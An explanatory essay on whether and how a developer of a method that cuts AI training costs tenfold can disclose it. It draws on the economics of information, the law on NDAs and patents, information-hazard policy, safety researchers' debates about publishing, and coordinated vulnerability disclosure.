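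The largest companies know more, since Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all commented on a draft of the framework. According to Axios, a White House official said in early August that the administration was talking to "many more" companies than those three. But *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that smaller and open-source developers were largely absent when the White House previewed the final version. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, objected that the public can't judge whether the government's tests are any good.

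More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the president to publish the framework. Their letter, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), accepted that there might be legitimate reasons to withhold parts of it. (ARI is Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group.)

Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued on 1 September to get the text under the Freedom of Information Act. The group argues that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release their products, with no oversight from Congress or the public (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The government calls the process voluntary, but *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) describes it as a licensing system in practice.

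*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the government first responded to the lawsuit with 132 pages in which nearly everything of interest was blacked out. On 30 October it refused to release another 30 records, including the seven-page framework. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy.

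Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the letter in which the government gave its reasons. The government argued that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". It also cited commercial confidentiality, since 28 of the 30 records were messages telling AI laboratories which "trusted partners" could use a model before its release, and officials had drawn those names from confidential customer lists. So some of this secrecy protects information that companies shared in confidence, and the developer would want the same protection for her own method.

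There are good reasons to keep some of the rest secret too. A company that knew the test questions could train its model to answer them, and a detailed account of what a model can do might help attackers. Neither reason seems to apply to the nondisclosure terms or the definition of a covered model, which the government could probably publish without revealing any tests. The government says it can't separate out any part of the records for release, and as of early November Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on this.

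## Why can an inventor lose an idea by showing it?

Companies want promises of confidentiality, from a government or anyone else, because readers can't unlearn an idea. Suppose the developer in the running example stops looking for a grant and offers to sell her training method to an AI company for $5 million. The company asks how it works. If she explains, its engineers can use the method whether or not the company pays her. If she doesn't, the company has no good reason to believe the method is worth $5 million.

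### Arrow's argument

The economist Kenneth Arrow explained in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) why markets work badly for information. Information often costs very little to pass on. Without legal protection, an inventor can't simply sell it on the open market, because the first buyer can reproduce it for almost nothing and undercut her.

The developer could keep the method to herself and use it, but she would probably gain less from it than any large AI company would. Arrow noted that the original owner of information may not be able to exploit it as well as others can. Cutting training costs by 90% saves $900 for someone who would have spent $1,000 on rented chips, and $90 million for a company that would have spent $100 million.

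So she needs a buyer, but he can't value the method until she shows it to him, and then he has it for free. This is called the disclosure paradox. It wouldn't arise if she kept enforceable rights over the method's use. Where those rights are incomplete, Arrow suggested, buyers may judge its worth by the average value of similar information in the past.

That average can be very low. Suppose a real tenfold saving is worth $10 million to a company and 1 in 1,000 such claims is real, the illustrative figure used earlier. The average claim is then worth $10,000. A developer with a real method would turn that down, but one with a mistaken method would gain by accepting it. *Conditional Recall* (2025) describes how sellers with valuable information then leave the market. The remaining claims are worth even less on average, so $10,000 is now too much to pay for one.

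Inventors often try to protect an idea by demonstrating it without showing how it works. Zeckhauser (1996), in *The challenge of contracting for technological information*, warns that merely showing something is feasible still reveals a lot, because rivals learn that the search is worth their effort. He cites Arrow's example of the Soviet atomic bomb. Americans worried about spies, but the most important leak may have been the public knowledge that the American bomb worked.

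Zeckhauser also describes a small software firm, Johnson–Grace, whose position was similar to the developer's. It had a superior method for compressing images, which America Online used. The firm resisted giving customers its source code, which would have helped them understand the system but also copy it. For a time it even refused to discuss another product with Microsoft, in case Microsoft learned that the product was possible and built its own. Some potential customers were equally guarded about their own systems. In January 1996 America Online bought the firm, which ended the problem between the two companies.

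### Patents and trade secrets

The usual legal protection is a patent, which lets an inventor explain the invention and sue anyone who uses it without permission. But *Strategic Disclosure*, a law review article, points out that the inventor must publish a description good enough for a skilled person to copy the invention. Governments order secrecy for a few sensitive applications, but most inventors can't patent an invention and also keep it secret.

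Patents are also slow. The average wait for a first response from the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) rose from 14.8 months at the end of 2020 to 20.5 months in January 2025, according to the office, and to 22 months by June 2026, according to Miller Johnson's *More Visibility Into Patent Timing at the USPTO* (2026). In April the USPTO (2026) announced that it was issuing first responses faster than new applications arrived, for the first time in nearly a decade. But it normally publishes applications 18 months after filing, so the developer's method could be public before an examiner had commented on it. She would also have to pay a patent lawyer, and far more if she had to sue.

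A patent covers an invention, so an inventor can't patent a bare idea such as "training could cost a tenth as much". A new formula for adjusting a model's weights might not be patentable either, because US courts treat mathematical formulas as abstract ideas. A detailed procedure for training a model on a computer would have a better chance, but a rival might avoid a narrow patent by changing one step.

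To show how hard it is to draw the boundary, Arrow gave the example of someone discovering that a certain metal resists high heat. Rewarding the discovery fully would mean charging everyone who uses the metal for that reason, and also the next inventor who gets the idea of testing related metals. Arrow thought patent laws would have to be "unimaginably complex" to manage this. In a 2012 Texas Law Review article, *Exchanging Information Without Intellectual Property*, the law professor Michael Burstein adds that designing around a patent is particularly easy in software. The developer would have trouble even detecting a copy, because a company trains its models on its own machines, where she can't see which optimiser it uses.

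Trade secret protection requires no application or publication. It covers almost any information that gives a business an advantage over competitors who lack it, including knowledge of what doesn't work, so the developer's failed training runs could count. The economists James Anton and Dennis Yao (2004) treat secrecy as a choice about how much to disclose, and study why firms are likely to rely on it more for their more significant inventions. The law protects information only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. If the developer emails her code to five companies with no conditions attached, she may lose that protection unless a court decides that the circumstances implied a duty of confidence.

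An NDA puts the promise in writing, provided the recipient signs before the inventor shows anything, but a breach is hard to prove. Anton and Yao (2008), in *Attracting Skeptical Buyers*, explain that a court must work out who knew what and when, and whether the recipient used the information. This is especially difficult when the recipient was already developing something similar, as any large AI company would be if the idea were a way to make training cheaper. Courts are also reluctant to enforce very high penalties. Entrepreneurs often hold back important details even after the other side has signed. *NDAI Agreements* (2025) proposes replacing the contract with sealed hardware.

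### Why professional readers refuse to sign

Many of the people an inventor most wants to reach won't sign an NDA. Venture capitalists, academic researchers and Hollywood producers routinely refuse, according to Hellmann and Perotti's *The Circulation of Ideas in Firms and Markets* (2011).

One reason investors avoid signing NDAs is the risk of lawsuits. Burstein reports that an early-stage venture capitalist may see up to 1,000 companies a year and invest in 20 to 30. Many of the proposals overlap. An investor who signed 1,000 NDAs would have made promises about most of the ideas in the field, including some they had already heard from someone else. They can't check for overlap first, because they have to sign before they hear the idea.

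Hellmann and Perotti offer another explanation, which doesn't depend on lawsuits. In their model, an unfinished idea is worth nothing until someone with the right skills helps complete it. People meet in random pairs, some bringing an idea and others coming only to listen. If their skills fit, the two develop the idea together and split the profit. If they don't, the listener may take the idea and look for a partner.

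Suppose two people meet, each of whom may have an idea, and one proposes that both sign an NDA, which costs a little to draw up. If both have ideas, the two promises cancel out and they have wasted the money. If only one has an idea, the NDA shifts money from the listener to the inventor, so the listener refuses. The inventor could threaten to say nothing, but her unfinished idea earns nothing while she keeps it secret, and the next person she meets will refuse too, so she shares the idea without an NDA.

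In this model, a market in which nobody signs an NDA is therefore always stable. A market in which everybody signs breaks down if enough people have ideas, because inventors will then risk showing theirs to someone who refuses to sign. For example, if people value money in the next round at 90% of what it is worth to them now, the market breaks down once more than about 78% of those looking for partners have an idea. This is unfortunate because universal NDAs would encourage more people to come up with ideas and could leave everyone better off.

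The developer fits the model if she needs somebody else's chips and expertise to show that her method works on large AI models. If she had already finished and tested it, she could wait for a reader willing to sign a confidentiality agreement. She could also take a job at a company. Hellmann and Perotti point out that employees accept trade secret obligations they would refuse from a stranger, and that a company risks its reputation if it cheats its own inventors. In principle, though, the employer owns what its employees invent.

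Some companies go further and ask the inventor to sign a waiver saying that they need not keep her idea secret or pay for using it, unless a patent or copyright protects it. In one survey of 243 corporations, cited by Anton and Yao, nearly half required a waiver before looking at an unsolicited idea. The clause about similar ideas in OpenAI's grant form is a milder version of such a waiver.

Anton and Yao argue that an inventor with a valuable idea may agree to this because looking at a protected idea is risky for a company. If the company later succeeds with its own product, the inventor may sue, and a court may wrongly find in her favour. Companies that doubt the idea is worth much will therefore refuse to look. An inventor with a strong idea can do better by giving up her right to sue, because more companies will look and bid against each other. Inventors with weak ideas have to do the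 same, since insisting on protection would reveal that their ideas are weak. Once everyone has waived protection, the inventor with a strong idea must reveal more of it to stand out.

If the developer starts by demanding an NDA, she may put off the readers she wants and seem to have little to offer. But she shouldn't volunteer a waiver either, because about half of the surveyed companies would review an idea without one.

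### Selling the rest by giving part away

An inventor without legal protection can reveal part of her idea and charge for the rest. Anton and Yao (2002), in *The Sale of Ideas*, work out when this succeeds. In their model, two rival companies try to develop the same product. Each might succeed without help, but the inventor's idea would improve its chances. A company makes money only if it alone succeeds, because competition would otherwise wipe out the profit.

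The inventor first shows part of the idea to both companies, which can use that part for free. Each then offers her a contract. No court could verify how much she told them, so the payment depends on whether the company makes the profit. The company pays her if it does, and she pays the company if it doesn't. She accepts one offer and tells that company the rest of the idea.

An inventor can't reveal knowledge she doesn't have, so a large disclosure shows that she knows at least that much. But she could reveal everything she knows and pretend there is more. Having to pay if the buyer fails discourages this, because a buyer is more likely to fail if the inventor was bluffing. However, she can't pay more than she owns. If she has little money, the penalty is a weak deterrent, and she has to give away more of the idea before the companies will believe her.

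Let *a* be a company's chance of success on its own, *t* its chance with the whole idea, *V* the profit and *L* the inventor's wealth. As long as *L* is less than *aV*, the results are:

chance of success with the free part = *L*/*V* + (1 − *L*/(*aV*)) × *t*

inventor's expected income = *L* × (*t* − *a*)/*a*

Suppose two companies each have a 20% chance of success alone and a 60% chance with the whole idea, and the profit is $10 million. An inventor with $100,000 must give away enough of the idea to raise both companies' chances to 58% (0.01 + 0.95 × 0.6). She can sell only the last two percentage points, which are worth $200,000 to her.

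| Inventor's wealth | Chance of success with the free part | Her expected income |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 59.8% | $20,000 |
| $100,000 | 58% | $200,000 |
| $1 million | 40% | $2 million |
| $2 million (the limit, *aV*) | 20%, so she gives nothing away | $4 million |

The profit *V* doesn't appear in the formula for her income. If the product were worth $100 million instead of $10 million, the inventor with $100,000 would still expect $200,000. The companies would offer more for the part she kept back, which would make bluffing more tempting. She would therefore have to disclose more to prove she wasn't bluffing.

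Her contract would also be risky. She has a 25% chance of receiving about $1.09 million, which she gets only if her buyer is the only one to succeed. Otherwise, she loses her entire $100,000. Anton and Yao assume that people care only about the average result, but few people with $100,000 in savings would accept those odds.

The two economists suggest that an inventor might find a financial backer before approaching a buyer, or go to market before she has spent all her money on development. She could also put something other than cash at risk, for example by accepting a low salary along with stock options. Burstein is sceptical of such models. He sees no evidence that people use these contracts, and he objects that the models assume the inventor has money to begin with.

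A developer can disclose part of her method and keep the rest secret only if the method has separable parts. If one part halves the cost of training and the others account for the remaining saving, she could disclose just the first. A one-line change to the optimiser can't be divided this way, so she would have to disclose all of it or nothing.

### Dealing in stages

Burstein argues that Arrow's paradox is less of an obstacle than it seems, because most information isn't like a stock tip, which a seller must either reveal or keep secret. His main example comes from a Boston-area biotechnology firm that licenses early-stage drugs to large pharmaceutical companies.

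The firm starts with a sales pitch that describes the disease, the market and some early data, but not the drug's chemical structure. If a company is interested, both sides sign a confidentiality agreement and the firm shares better evidence that the drug works. After they have outlined a deal, the firm hands over the raw data, including toxicity results. At that stage it may show the structure to a few people, or to an independent "clean team" that evaluates it for both sides. Everyone else sees the structure only when the parties negotiate the final contract. The patent on the drug gives little protection this early because a competitor could develop a similar molecule that the patent doesn't cover.

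Companies almost never go to court over these confidentiality agreements. Buyers keep to them mainly because only a few large companies can buy such drugs, and one that stole from a small firm would lose access to later deals. Signing an agreement also shows the industry that the talks are serious, which makes cheating more damaging to a company's reputation. The biotechnology firm is also several years ahead, so a company that stole its idea would still be far behind.

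The developer could copy the first few steps by showing her training curves to anyone, letting a serious buyer supervise a training run, and explaining the optimiser only after they agree on a price. But she doesn't have a lead of several years, because her method is a one-line change that a good engineer could add to a training program in an afternoon. She would be safer if the method took a lot of skill to use. Burstein describes a biotechnology entrepreneur who gives potential partners free access to his laboratories because they can't reproduce the technology without his scientists' know-how.

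Reputation also protects an independent developer less than it protects a small drug firm. A pharmaceutical company expects to negotiate with many small firms, which hear about each other's experiences. The developer may sell only one method in her life, and if a company stole it, she would have to persuade other people that it had. Academic researchers rely on the custom of crediting whoever had the idea first. That would help her if she wanted recognition, but it wouldn't pay for developing the method.

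Burstein based the drug example on interviews and documents from one firm. He presents his examples as proof that such deals exist, not that they are common.

### When the reader is a charity

A charity that funds safety research doesn't want to buy or sell the method, so only half of the paradox applies to it. It still can't judge the method before seeing it, but it has a reason to pay afterwards, because a grant covers work that the developer hasn't done yet, such as tests on larger models.

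Arrow's analysis supports this arrangement. He argued that once a discovery exists, everyone should be able to use it for no more than the cost of passing it on, but inventors then have no financial reason to invest in research. In an ideal socialist economy, he wrote, the inventor's reward would not depend on what users pay. A research grant works in a similar way on a small scale, since the charity pays for the research and others can use the results for free.

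That suits a developer who wants to fund her research, but not one who hopes to get rich from it. A charity that thinks the method is beneficial may want her to publish it, and one that thinks it is dangerous may want nobody to use it. Either outcome could leave her with nothing to sell, even if nobody steals the method.

She would also have less bargaining power than the inventor in Anton and Yao's model. That inventor gets a good offer after showing her idea privately to one company because she could still go public and attract a rival bidder. A charity has no competitor to worry about. If the method is hazardous, a threat to publish it would look like blackmail, and a developer who feared harm wouldn't want to carry it out.

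The method could still leak if one of the charity's reviewers later joined an AI company. Arrow listed staff moving between firms as one of the ways information spreads.

If a respected charity publicly confirmed that the tenfold saving was real, every AI company would know that it was worth looking for, even if every reader kept the details secret. A developer who still hopes to sell her method would do better to ask the charity to confirm the result privately to a buyer she has chosen.

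## What makes a technical result dangerous to share?

A charity's public confirmation of the tenfold saving could do harm even if it revealed nothing about the method. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) covers cases like this in its catalogue of ways true information can hurt people. It sorts them partly by what one person passes to another, a useful distinction for a developer deciding what to put in a letter.

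### Data, ideas and attention

A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. An AI example would be the weights of a model that is very good at breaking into computers, since anybody with the file and enough chips could run it.

An idea hazard is a general idea that is dangerous to share even without the details. Bostrom's example is the idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb, which might be all the guidance a well-prepared weapons developer needs. A one-sentence description of the developer's change to the optimiser would also be an idea hazard.

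An attention hazard comes from pointing to something that is already public. Suppose the developer's trick appeared years ago in a paper that nobody followed up, along with a thousand other proposals for cheaper training. If each costs $10,000 to test, a company would spend about $5 million on average before finding the right one. Someone who tells the company which paper to read saves it nearly all of that money.

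The *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) of Conjecture, an AI safety start-up, has examples of all of these. Conjecture told its staff not to leak code that trains networks faster, or a new technique or theory for doing so. They also couldn't let outsiders know that Conjecture was using a published technique for faster training, or was even interested in one.

Silence can attract attention too. Bostrom warns that an adversary who notices a clumsy attempt to hide an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable. During the Second World War the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov wrote to Stalin to urge work on an atomic bomb, arguing in part that scientists in America, Britain and Germany had abruptly stopped publishing on fission. A safety organisation could draw attention to a dangerous result in the same way if it described every grant but one on its website, or refused to comment only when a result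 was dangerous. To avoid this, it would have to keep quiet about some harmless results as well.

Bostrom treats the theft of an idea separately, as a risk to a firm's competitive position. A fear that cheaper training would do harm fits what he calls a development hazard, in which progress in a field gives people new abilities and some of those abilities have bad consequences, even if nobody is currently an enemy. This category is too broad to determine what to keep secret, since it includes medical advances that save infants' lives. Bostrom also thinks that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to ignore it.

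### Every reader is another chance of a leak

Conjecture wrote its policy because "trust does not scale". If each of 30 people keeps every secret with a probability of 99%, all of them do so with a probability of 0.99³⁰, or 74%. At 95% each, the figure falls to 21%, and at 90% it falls to 4%. The same sum for smaller groups shows why a developer should ask how many people will read her application:

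| People who know | Each 99% reliable | Each 95% reliable | Each 90% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97% | 86% | 73% |
| 10 | 90% | 60% | 35% |
| 30 | 74% | 21% | 4% |

These reliability figures are illustrative. The calculation also assumes that each person behaves independently, but people who share an office and a chat server may well fail together. That makes perfect secrecy somewhat more likely than the table suggests, though a leak may then be larger. The chance of a leak also grows over time. Someone with a 99% chance of keeping a secret in any given month has only a 30% chance of keeping it for ten years.

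Conjecture sorted its projects into three levels. Secret information went only to named individuals, private information to groups such as the whole company or another research team, and public information could go to anybody. Every secret or private project had an access document, which listed who knew about it and which facts they could discuss more freely. The chief executive, Connor Leahy, served as coordinator, with access to all of these projects, and settled doubtful cases. Any new technical project that could conceivably make AI more capable was supposed to start as secret.

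To share a secret with someone new, a team member had to raise it with the project leader, then inform everyone who already knew the secret and give them a chance to object. The coordinator could veto the addition even if nobody objected. Staff had to share secrets aloud rather than in writing where possible. If an outsider asked directly, staff had to say openly that they were following a policy of withholding information, and explain why.

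Conjecture kept secrets by project rather than by individual insight, because one secret is easier to keep track of than a hundred. This meant hiding some harmless facts along with the dangerous ones. Conjecture also accepted that researchers who can't discuss their work may duplicate each other's efforts and miss out on colleagues' questions. It designed the rules to prevent accidental leaks, not to stop spies.

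The policy has probably stopped operating. In March 2026 Leahy announced that Conjecture was winding down and that he was joining ControlAI, a non-profit working to prevent human extinction from superintelligent AI. Conjecture had relied on the threat of dismissal and a ruined reputation, and it can't dismiss anyone once it has closed. Its former employees still know whatever they learned, though any NDAs they signed may still bind them. A developer who trusts a young organisation with a secret should ask what will happen to that secret if the organisation shuts down.

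### It takes only one person to publish

People also release dangerous results on purpose, because they believe it will do more good than harm. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that this will happen too often if each person decides alone. It gives the hypothetical example of a group of scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of the group think it is too risky to publish, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

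Suppose *N* people could each publish a result that would do harm, and each has a probability *p* of wrongly judging it safe. Then:

chance that at least one of them publishes = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

If ten people each independently have a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to release a dangerous result, the chance that at least one of them releases it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

Everyone in this model is unselfish, and each person's estimate of the value of publishing is wrong by a random amount that is as likely to be too high as too low. If the true harm is as large as a typical error (one standard deviation), each person has a 16% chance of thinking that publication would be beneficial. The chance that at least one person thinks so is about 50% with four people and 82% with ten. The average of ten estimates would probably be close to the truth, but the result gets published if even one person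 thinks it should be.

This assumes the errors are independent. If all ten people relied on the same mistaken expert, they would all be right or wrong together, and the chance of release would be 10% instead of 65%. Most real groups are probably in between, particularly in a small field where people read the same forums.

Two disclosures about nuclear weapons may be examples. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each kept it secret. Staff at the Progressive, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed secrecy kept nuclear policy in the hands of a small elite. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction, and vowed to tell no one. When war broke out he feared a German bomb and told colleagues, which set off Britain's bomb project. He later concluded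 he had overestimated the German threat. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to judge whether either disclosure was a mistake.

People who face this problem could compare notes, but discussing a hazardous result spreads it further. They could also require a larger apparent benefit before publishing. In one version of the model, a person who is the only one able to publish should do so if the benefit looks greater than zero. If two people could publish, each should do so only if the benefit looks larger than about half the typical error in estimating it. With four people, it should look larger than the full typical error.

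Another option is to let somebody else decide. An earlier version of the paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas's *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), points out that even letting the tallest person decide would remove the group's tilt towards action. The tallest person might still be wrong, so the three philosophers prefer to defer to existing laws and customs that have the same effect. For example, after two studies that some people thought could help bioweapons development, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for easily misused information and seek outside advice on those that contained it. A safety organisation could review a lone developer's result in a similar way, if she was willing to accept an answer she didn't like.

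Giving everyone a veto creates the opposite problem, because one mistaken person can block a harmless result. Conjecture required every project member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders to agree before its staff made private information public. If ten people each have a veto, and each independently mistakes a harmless result for a dangerous one 10% of the time, they will block it 65% of the time.

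Some critics think people invoke the unilateralist's curse too readily. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* notes that people bring it up especially when they want to stop somebody else from acting. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that it is a mistake to assume the curse affects all decision-makers, however rational. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, adds that the curse matters only for ideas that many people have, and that such ideas probably won't stay secret for long. He is probably right about that, but a year's delay could still be worthwhile.

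### Most ideas spread to nobody

Wentworth is also less worried about leaks than Conjecture was. He starts from the assumption that nobody cares. The typical paper gets almost no citations except from its own author, and most people who cite a paper haven't read all of it. He estimates that each person who learns of an idea tells fewer than one other person on average, which in epidemic terms is a reproduction rate below one.

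If ten people learn of an idea and each person who hears it tells an average of 0.5 new people, it reaches five more people, then two or three more, and stops spreading after about 20 people in total. If each person tells an average of 1.5 new people, the tenth round of sharing alone reaches about 577 people.

Engineers have good reason to ignore most ideas, because many that sound clever don't work and testing one can take months. So they wait for evidence, and in Wentworth's model a striking demonstration gets their attention. A famous author can get their attention without a demonstration.

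By this reasoning, the developer's letter is fairly safe to send, since hardly anyone would believe it. But a chart comparing two training runs, one costing a tenth as much as the other, is the kind of demonstration engineers notice, so the evidence that convinces a reviewer can also spread the idea. A private demonstration limits the danger because it convinces one tester without reaching anyone else. If the organisation then endorses the result in public, however, it supplies both a demonstration and a famous name.

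Conjecture's arithmetic gives only the chance that somebody leaks an idea, and a leak may do nothing if the idea is a vague theory that would take a year to turn into software. But anyone who hears about the developer's method can test it that afternoon. Wentworth wouldn't rely on obscurity here either. He advises against publishing research that would directly make AI more capable, and in some cases against telling anyone about it. He expects most secrecy to last only until the researcher has tried the idea on a small scale and found out whether it matters. He thinks researchers need protection against spies only in the rare cases where a result would bring very large and immediate gains and an adversary is likely to be looking.

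A result's obscurity also depends on its author staying unknown. If a developer becomes well known for a second discovery, people will read her old posts about the first.

Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, raised a more serious objection. He worries about the few pioneers working on whatever comes after today's AI, and compares them to someone trying to build the first rocket while everyone else follows the news about faster trains. The rocket builder needs heat-resistant tiles and will dig through obscure papers to find them. Wentworth conceded that his own work could be what such a pioneer is looking for.

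Another commenter pointed out that an AI system trained on the internet has time to read everything. So does an AI agent that someone sends to search for ways to cut training costs, and it won't skip a post just because nobody cited it.

### Should anyone publish AI ideas?

Tamsin Leake, who also works on AI safety, would stop publishing almost all of them. She wants ideas about AI to stay in private conversations between trusted researchers in alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. She argues that far more people, with far more money, are trying to build powerful AI than to make it safe, and that almost any safe design is only a few changes away from an unsafe one. She thinks a result should be published only if it helps alignment more than it helps people build powerful AI.

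Leake argues that an idea already being public is no excuse for spreading it further. If a ship has 85% sailed, she writes, people shouldn't push it to 87%. But she admits that no infrastructure exists for sharing such work privately, and suggests that researchers keep it to themselves, which would leave the developer with nobody to write to.

Leake's post drew a lot of disagreement. One commenter, leogao, thought she greatly underestimated how hard it is to find an idea that would make AI much more capable, because people in the field have plenty of ideas but don't know which ones are correct. This is a good argument against worrying about every blog post, but it is also a reason for a safety organisation to be careful with its verdicts, since confirming that a method works would supply the knowledge that leogao considers valuable.

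leogao also excluded researchers who work directly on making AI more capable, and thought they should simply not do it. Another critic of Leake's conclusion told anyone who had found a cheap trick for better training, and had confirmed it by experiment, to reconsider publishing. The developer has found such a trick, so even people who think Leake goes much too far might tell her to hold back.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of alignment, objects to relying on obscurity for a different reason. She doubts her research could help if nobody cares about it, since other researchers must first build on it and whoever builds AGI must know about it to use it. Many talented people also want recognition, which they can't get in a field that tries to go unnoticed. Kosoy accepts that her work might speed up AI, but she thinks the world has better chances if AI advances through theoretical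 insight than through trial and error, even if it arrives sooner.

Wentworth replied that useful work doesn't need a large audience, because people who know what to look for will find it. This is hard to reconcile with his concession to Byrnes, since the pioneers he worries about also know what to look for. Kosoy's objection is strong for research that makes AI safer, but if the developer's method only makes training cheaper, leaving it unread does little harm to safety.

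Paul Christiano, who helped to start the evaluation team that later became METR, argued for more openness in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023). He mainly wanted evaluators to publish what AI systems can and can't do. He argued that a company that underestimates its own model will take too few precautions, and that governments are more likely to act when they can see what the models do. In his view, people who build AI already have a good sense of its abilities, so most of the benefit goes to outsiders. His "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing this information are five to ten times the harm from speeding up AI.

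Part of Christiano's argument concerned language model agents, programs that let a model carry out a task in many steps. He guessed that speeding up progress on agents by one day would slow later progress by half a day, because researchers would already have made the easy improvements. He also guessed that a day of technical safety work would be worth about twice as much once AI was very powerful. On those figures, the half day gained later would be worth as much as the day lost now (0.5 × 2 = 1), and he expected the value of extra time for policy to rise even more. But this argument relied on companies neglecting agents, which they no longer do.

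Christiano's view gives the developer only limited support. He was willing to publish small improvements to the design of agents when evaluators couldn't separate them from the test results, but he discouraged people from speeding up agents on purpose. A cheaper way to train models would also be useful mainly to the people who build them. If the developer published only the size of the saving, both governments and her rivals would learn something useful.

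Secrecy can also damage the field that practises it. One writer complained about this in the effective altruism movement's work on biosecurity, the effort to prevent engineered pandemics and other biological disasters. Senior people disagree about what is too dangerous to discuss, and often can't explain their judgments without revealing the information. Newcomers therefore defer to them and fixate on a few approved projects. When the movement's biosecurity groups advise governments, they can't give all their reasons, and others in biosecurity have become suspicious of them.

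Protective equipment is one of the approved projects. According to the writer, powered respirators for 1% of the world's population would cost $40 billion, at $500 each, and last about five years. Whether that is a good use of money depends on how likely a catastrophic pandemic is and how it would spread, and people in the field are reluctant to discuss both in detail. The writer suggested a manual on hazardous information, a hotline for doubtful cases and a private forum with controlled membership.

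The head of one biosecurity grant programme agreed that the field was too opaque, but thought much of the opacity had little to do with dangerous information. Their own organisation published little, partly because writing things up took time and partly to protect its public image and its relationships with donors. Bostrom quotes an essay in which Arthur Kantrowitz takes a harsher view of motives, arguing that people with access to secrets gain status from them and so come to see publication as a threat. An organisation that asks a developer to keep quiet should therefore be able to give the developer a reason that doesn't depend on its own convenience.

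### What a reviewer should ask

A reviewer who thinks a result is probably real still has to estimate what would happen if it spread, partly by asking who would gain. Bostrom gives the example of weapons that destroy electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. The United States might choose not to develop them aggressively, because it depends on electronics more than its adversaries do and would suffer more if everyone had them.

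A method that makes training ten times cheaper reduces costs for everyone, but it doesn't give everyone a new ability. Suppose a model with some dangerous capability costs $5 million to train. The largest companies can already afford that, so the method only saves them money. A group with $500,000 couldn't train the model before and now can. The reviewer should therefore consider who would become able to afford such a model, as well as who would save the most.

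The reviewer should also ask how soon others would find the same thing. Rotblat assumed that scientists elsewhere were doing similar experiments, and he was right. Christiano recalls that several people independently discovered chain of thought, in which a language model writes out its reasoning before it answers, within two months of the release of GPT-3, an early large language model. If rivals are likely to find the developer's method within three months, secrecy delays them by three months at most, and a slow review could take that long. How she found the method gives some indication of how soon others will, since more people could combine two recent papers than could repeat a discovery that took years of unusual experiments. Her own estimate is less useful, because she can't see what companies have found and kept secret.

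Finally, a warning is useful only if someone can act on it. The discovery in the HIV example could also help people develop defences, which gave the scientists a reason to publish. A software vendor can write a patch for a flaw during an embargo, before the public hears about it. No patch can undo a discovery that makes training cheaper, but some people could still prepare for it. A regulator who judges a model's power by the computation used to train it would want to know that the estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten, and so would a company deciding which customers may rent large numbers of chips. Both would need good evidence of how large the saving is and which models it works for, but they wouldn't need to see the line of code.

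## How are software flaws disclosed, and does the method work for AI capabilities?

Coordinated disclosure means telling the people who can fix a flaw before telling the public. It came out of years of quarrels between software companies and security researchers. Researchers sometimes published flaws immediately, companies sometimes denied them or treated the researchers as attackers, and users suffered the consequences, according to Aspen Digital, part of the American think tank the Aspen Institute.

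### From private report to public notice

A researcher who finds a flaw writes privately to the vendor, whoever maintains the software. The report has to include technical details because the vendor first checks whether the flaw is real. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes this step for PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites. A small group of volunteers and paid contractors handles the reports, and one of them reads each report and tries to reproduce the problem before the team gives a verdict. A researcher who said a flaw was too dangerous to explain would not convince the vendor, just as the developer in the running example does not convince a funder.

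If the flaw is real, the vendor and the finder agree on an embargo, and the vendor writes and tests a patch. When many companies distribute the same software, the vendor may give them the patch early so they can all release it together. The embargo ends when the vendor publishes the patch, with a notice of which versions have the flaw and how to update.

The notice also gives attackers a chance to exploit the flaw before everyone updates. They can compare the old and new versions of the program and work back to the flaw. Anyone who hasn't updated is then in more danger than before, so the patch needs to be ready before the public hears about the flaw.

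The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) tells maintainers to think of a private report as "a head start" and assures them that they decide the timeline, though some people who find flaws don't accept that.

### What a 90-day deadline does

A vendor left to itself has little reason to hurry. A patch takes up engineers' time, while a hidden flaw costs the vendor nothing until somebody attacks, and the harm then falls mostly on users. Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, therefore sets a date. These are the current terms of Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, counting from the day of the report:

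| What happens | When Project Zero publishes the details |
|---|---|
| The vendor releases a patch on day 47 | Day 77 |
| The vendor releases a patch on day 83 | Day 113 |
| The vendor gets extra time and releases a patch by day 104 | Day 120 |
| The vendor has no patch and no extra time | Day 90 |
| Attackers are already using the flaw, and the vendor releases a patch within 7 days | 30 days after the patch |
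| Attackers are already using the flaw, and the vendor has no patch or extra time | Day 7 |

A vendor that releases a patch on day 89 gives its users 30 days to update before the finder publishes the details. If the vendor misses the deadline, its users are exposed to a published flaw with no patch, and everyone can see that the vendor is at fault. The finder stays silent for three months about a discovery that could make headlines. In return, the vendor can't delay publication indefinitely by repeatedly asking for another month.

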